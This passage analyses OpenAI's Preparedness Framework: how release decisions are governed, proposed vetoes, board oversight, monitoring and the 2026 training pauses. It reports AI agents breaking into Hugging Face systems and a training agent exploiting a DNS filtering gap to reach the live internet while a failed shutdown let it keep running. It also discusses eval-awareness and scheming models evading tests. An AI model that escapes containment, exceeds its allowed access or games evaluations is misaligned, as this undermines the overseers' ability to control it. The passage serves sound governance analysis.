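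OpenAI partly closed the internal-use gap. It now required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use by its own staff of a model rated High in cybersecurity. But for a model rated High in self-improvement, the category closest to Akash's concern, it required only stronger security. Stein-Perlman tentatively wished that OpenAI also required misalignment safeguards for internal use of these models.

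He was glad that OpenAI had addressed misalignment in internal use at all, after the beta's single "extremely frustrating" sentence on alignment. But OpenAI had promised to "sufficiently minimize" the risk without saying how sure it had to be that it had done so. It also seemed to accept good behaviour in tests as possible evidence of alignment, even though a scheming model could misbehave too rarely for testers to notice. He called version 2 "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks".

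### High and Critical models in practice

OpenAI has since had to use the levels that seemed remote in 2023. It rated ChatGPT Agent, released in July 2025, High for biological risk, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). By December 2025, it was treating each new model as if it might reach High in cybersecurity. Its models' scores on one hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

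OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported on 7 August that the company had rated several earlier models, including GPT-5.6-Sol, High for cyber capabilities and could not rule out that its next model, Astra, was Critical. The company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent.

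Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (a stage of training that rewards successful behaviour) for its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's largest planned run was still on hold. The two main reasons OpenAI gave were the evidence about Astra and an incident in which other OpenAI models had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety. In December 2023, a commenter had proposed a prediction market on whether a High or Critical score would ever lead to a publicly known pause.

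Mowshowitz had wanted OpenAI to act before it was certain that a model was Critical, and it did so with Astra. But it continued some training and testing under the new controls, so it was still relying on safeguards around a model that might already have Critical abilities. OpenAI estimated that one of those safeguards, monitoring, took roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored.

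OpenAI also announced that it would revise the framework again. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. The company hopes to eventually produce full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear power industries use.

OpenAI calculated in mid-August that its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of effort by AI agents for every human workday (Fortune, 2026). This measures effort, so it doesn't show how much faster the research went, but it makes Akash's concern about internal use much less hypothetical.

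OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, set out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. The beta's deployment rule had applied only to external release. For internal deployment, OpenAI tests the model's alignment and closely monitors its behaviour. A good test result could still be misleading if the model recognises the tests, a problem that OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses as "eval-awareness".

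## Who could stop a release: leadership, the board and the proposed vetoes

Under the beta, OpenAI's leadership decided whether to release a model or keep training it, and only the board could overrule that decision. OpenAI (2023) set out the procedure in the last part of the document:

1. The Preparedness team tests the models, forecasts changes in risk and suggests protective measures. It sends a monthly report to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), leadership and the board.
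2. The SAG weighs the evidence. Its chair forwards the case to leadership, with draft next steps and the reasons for them, and shares it with the board.
3. Leadership decides, and oversees any mitigations.
4. The board may review the decision, reverse it or order a different course.

Leadership also appoints the members and chair of the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), in consultation with the board. Membership rotates yearly, though leadership may reappoint people. The chair makes any final decision the SAG has to take. OpenAI asks the group to keep its recommendations as targeted and undisruptive as safety allows, and to treat a pause as the last resort. Leadership can also act without the SAG, which has no power to "filibuster".

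Any team could propose a change to the framework through the same process, with the evidence for and against it, and leadership would decide. In principle, a chief executive who wanted to release a model rated High could therefore approve a new definition of High, unless the board intervened.

The board would receive documentation without having to ask for it. Independent auditors would check the evaluations, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would set how often audits took place, and leadership or the board could request additional ones.

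In an emergency, the Preparedness team could ask the SAG to fast-track its report, and the SAG's chair would work out an immediate response with leadership. Akash praised this as a direct line from the team to leadership, although the request goes to the SAG. The SAG would also call yearly safety drills so that people could practise their default responses and test whether these held up under pressure from OpenAI's business and culture. Leadership had the final say on drills and audits too, subject to the board.

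### The board's power to reverse a decision

Mowshowitz thought it very good that the board had an explicit override, because it gave the directors an option other than firing the chief executive, as the board had done in November 2023. A director who objected to a release could now try to stop it without starting a fight over who ran the company.

Stein-Perlman believed that no frontier lab had previously promised its board specific information, or any specific power besides removing the chief executive. A commenter corrected him by quoting Anthropic's policy, in which the company had already promised to share test results promptly with its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the directors. The board had to approve changes to the policy, after consultation with the trust. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, would report to the board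 and the trust every quarter and point out any failures to carry out the policy.

Anthropic's promise about changes to the rules was stronger, because its board had to approve them in advance. OpenAI's leadership could approve a change and leave the board to reverse it. But the passages the commenter quoted did not give Anthropic's board the power to reverse an individual release, which OpenAI's board had.

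Mowshowitz pointed out that if one party makes decisions and another can overrule them, in theory the second party is making the decisions, but he doubted it would be that simple in practice. He asked how OpenAI would keep the directors fully informed and make sure they felt able to use their power, and how the directors could defer properly to leadership without deferring too much.

Akash had a similar doubt about the board's older power to remove the chief executive. The post first said that the board "can" do this, but Akash crossed that out and wrote "might be able to".

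The edit was fair, since most of the directors who had just removed the chief executive had lost their seats. Blocking a single model might not provoke the same staff revolt, because a delayed product is a much smaller grievance than the loss of a chief executive. The board might therefore be able to block a model even if it could not, in practice, remove a chief executive.

### Vetoes and outside advisers

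Mowshowitz's main worry was that the beta treated decisions to proceed and decisions to halt in the same way. He wanted proceeding to be harder, with the Preparedness team, the SAG, leadership and the board all required to sign off before a potentially risky release or before development continued past a checkpoint. Leadership would still make the ordinary decisions, and people could disagree without using their veto.

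He also wanted to give each of the four a "big red button" that would halt things instantly in an emergency, until people had time to consider the problem properly. Suppose the Preparedness team finds out late on a Saturday that a model in training is getting around its restrictions, and the chief executive is on a plane. Under the beta, the team asks the SAG for an urgent review, and the SAG's chair tries to reach leadership. With the button, the team could stop the run before the review.

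Mowshowitz's example was the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart shortly after its launch in 1986, killing all seven people on board. The engineers could advise against the launch but not veto it, and those who decided were under political pressure. Mowshowitz thought his arrangement would have prevented the launch. The analogy works well for dangers that staff have already noticed, as the shuttle's engineers had, but a veto doesn't help with dangers that everyone has missed.

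Akash proposed a narrower change, giving the SAG's chair and the head of the Preparedness team vetoes over development and deployment. If either of them thought the chance of catastrophe was unacceptably high, Akash thought that was a good reason not to go ahead, even if the chief executive believed the model was safe.

SaferAI wanted the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) to include some members from outside OpenAI, to reduce blind spots, and Mowshowitz liked the idea. Outsiders would have less to lose by giving unwelcome advice. But they would still only be advisers, and OpenAI's leadership would have appointed them under the beta framework.

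A commenter on Akash's post thought vetoes were quite possibly a good idea, but less obviously so than they seemed, because giving a role a veto changes who gets appointed to it. Leadership might happily appoint a sharp, independent critic to an advisory role, but choose someone more agreeable if the role came with the power to block a release. The commenter would rather have someone who spots problems and has to persuade others than someone who has a veto but doesn't notice the problems.

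Some invented numbers show how this could happen. If the post carries a veto, leadership picks a compliant official, who spots 30% of dangerous releases and blocks all of those. Without the veto, it picks an independent official, who spots 80% and persuades leadership to stop half of them, or 40% of all dangerous releases. In this example, adding the veto makes OpenAI less safe.

The veto is better if the independent official persuades leadership less than 37.5% of the time. At 37.5%, the two officials do equally well, since 37.5% of 80% is 30%. Persuasion is probably least likely to work when a release is worth a lot of money, which is also when people would most want a veto.

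The result also reverses if leadership sometimes appoints the independent official despite the veto, since that official would stop all 80%. If this happens one time in five, the average with a veto is 40% (a fifth of 80% plus four fifths of 30%), the same as without it. If it happens more often, the veto is better on average. So the commenter's objection holds only if leadership is both fairly open to persuasion and quite determined to avoid appointing strong veto-holders. That combination is possible, but a leadership that listens to critics has less reason to avoid appointing them.

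On the other hand, the example assumes that the compliant official uses the veto on every danger they spot, which they may not dare to do. If they used it on only half of those, they would stop just 15% of all dangers.

The objection is strongest against Akash's proposal, because leadership appoints the SAG's chair. If the board made that appointment, leadership could no longer choose a chair for being agreeable. The objection applies less to Mowshowitz's version, since the board itself holds one of his four vetoes. But more vetoes mean more false alarms. If each of the four independently blocked 5% of safe releases by mistake, together they would block about 19%. To avoid this, people would often have to disagree without using their vetoes, as Mowshowitz hopes they would.

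### Releases by Microsoft

None of these vetoes would have bound Microsoft. If Microsoft could deploy the models that OpenAI shared with it, as Stein-Perlman feared, it could release a model in its own products even after the SAG's chair had blocked the release at OpenAI. OpenAI's list of possible mitigations included "alerting distribution partners", who could ignore the alert.

The deal's exclusion of artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not necessarily have helped. A model that was excellent at designing pathogens but mediocre at most other jobs would not meet the definition of AGI, so the deal would still cover it. OpenAI could have avoided this problem by applying its deployment rule before handing a model over, but the beta did not commit it to doing so.

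### What OpenAI changed afterwards

Altman was not on the board when OpenAI published the beta. He rejoined it in March 2024, along with three new directors, so he again had a vote in the body that could reverse his decisions. In May 2024, the board set up a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. He left it that September, when Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair.

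In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI assigned this committee to oversee leadership's safety decisions. The SAG remained an internal group of OpenAI leaders, and leadership could approve or reject its recommendations. OpenAI therefore adopted neither the vetoes Akash had proposed nor the outside members SaferAI had proposed.

The SAG's advice became more important in Version 2. The SAG now reviews one report on a model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and advises leadership on whether the model is safe enough to deploy. Under the beta, a model had to score Medium or below to be deployed, and leadership would have had to dispute a score or change a definition to get around that rule. Version 2 depends more on judgement, so it matters more who makes the final decision.

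The board's side may have gained more. According to AI2Work's *Who is Zico Kolter?*, an agreement connected with OpenAI's conversion to a public-benefit corporation gives the committee a unilateral veto over releases that fail its standards. The article is a weak source for the exact terms. If it is right about the veto, though, this is close to one of the four vetoes Mowshowitz wanted, and the chief executive does not simply appoint the people who hold it.

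OpenAI's May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the company's obligations under laws such as the European Union's AI Act. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as its own approach to the most serious risks, including practices that go beyond what the law requires.

Neither the board nor its committee is publicly known to have reversed a release. The directors may have agreed with leadership every time, leadership may have avoided proposing anything they would reject, or the directors may have felt unable to intervene. Mowshowitz's questions are hard to answer from outside the company.

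### The pauses of 2026

When OpenAI paused work on its models in 2026, it presented the pauses as its own choice. Neither its announcement about Astra on 7 August nor the one about reinforcement learning on 18 August mentions the SAG or the board. A White House official said OpenAI had voluntarily informed the government of its plan to delay Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By September, Altman was himself calling for the industry to slow down. The pauses are therefore weak evidence of what would happen if the Preparedness team wanted to stop and leadership did not.

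They did lead OpenAI to build something like Mowshowitz's red button. In August, OpenAI said that its most serious monitoring alerts page its safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. When in doubt, the teams are now expected to stop, an asymmetry that Mowshowitz had found lacking in the beta. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the activity is halted immediately at that point, but OpenAI's wording leaves the pause to people.

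The arrangement failed an early test on 20 September. An AI agent doing a search task in a training run was supposed to have access only to a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in the filtering of the Domain Name System, which translates website names into network addresses, and reached a public chatbot. Monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026), but the automatic shutdown did not work and the model kept running for another two and a half hours.

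OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had assumed in its safety case that the model could not reach the live internet. The pause became public just after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026) linked the two. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) noted that OpenAI's incident report instead attributes the pause to the escape. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026). The company told reporters that it expected to "hit pause" again.

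In November, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research infrastructure. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, the software checks whether a research job still has permission to run each time the job requests more output from a model. A monitor can withdraw that permission directly if the risk is serious enough. Stopping the output can take up to 35 seconds because stored permissions take time to expire. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software blocks every request until the service is back.

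If this had worked in September, the run could have ended less than a minute after the first alert. But Control Room covers research, and a fast way to carry out a stop does not determine who can order one. Leadership still decides whether to release a finished model.

The pauses of 2026 fit the prediction market that a commenter had proposed in December 2023, on a public pause triggered by a High or Critical score, to different degrees:

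| When | What OpenAI paused | Reason | Did a risk level trigger it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | Research use of frontier models that could run code or reach the internet | The break-in at Hugging Face | No |
| 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet new security requirements | Possible Critical cyber capabilities | Very nearly |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models intended for release | The break-in and the evidence about Astra | Partly |
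| September to 1 October | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | The escape onto the live internet | No |

A strict judge could still answer no, because the commenter had left the deadline blank and OpenAI had dropped the scorecard by 2026. The Astra pause on 7 August is close enough to count as a yes in substance. OpenAI had only failed to rule out a Critical rating, but the beta's rules were also meant to apply to forecast ratings. A High rating alone has not led to a publicly known pause, and OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with that rating, relying on its safeguards.
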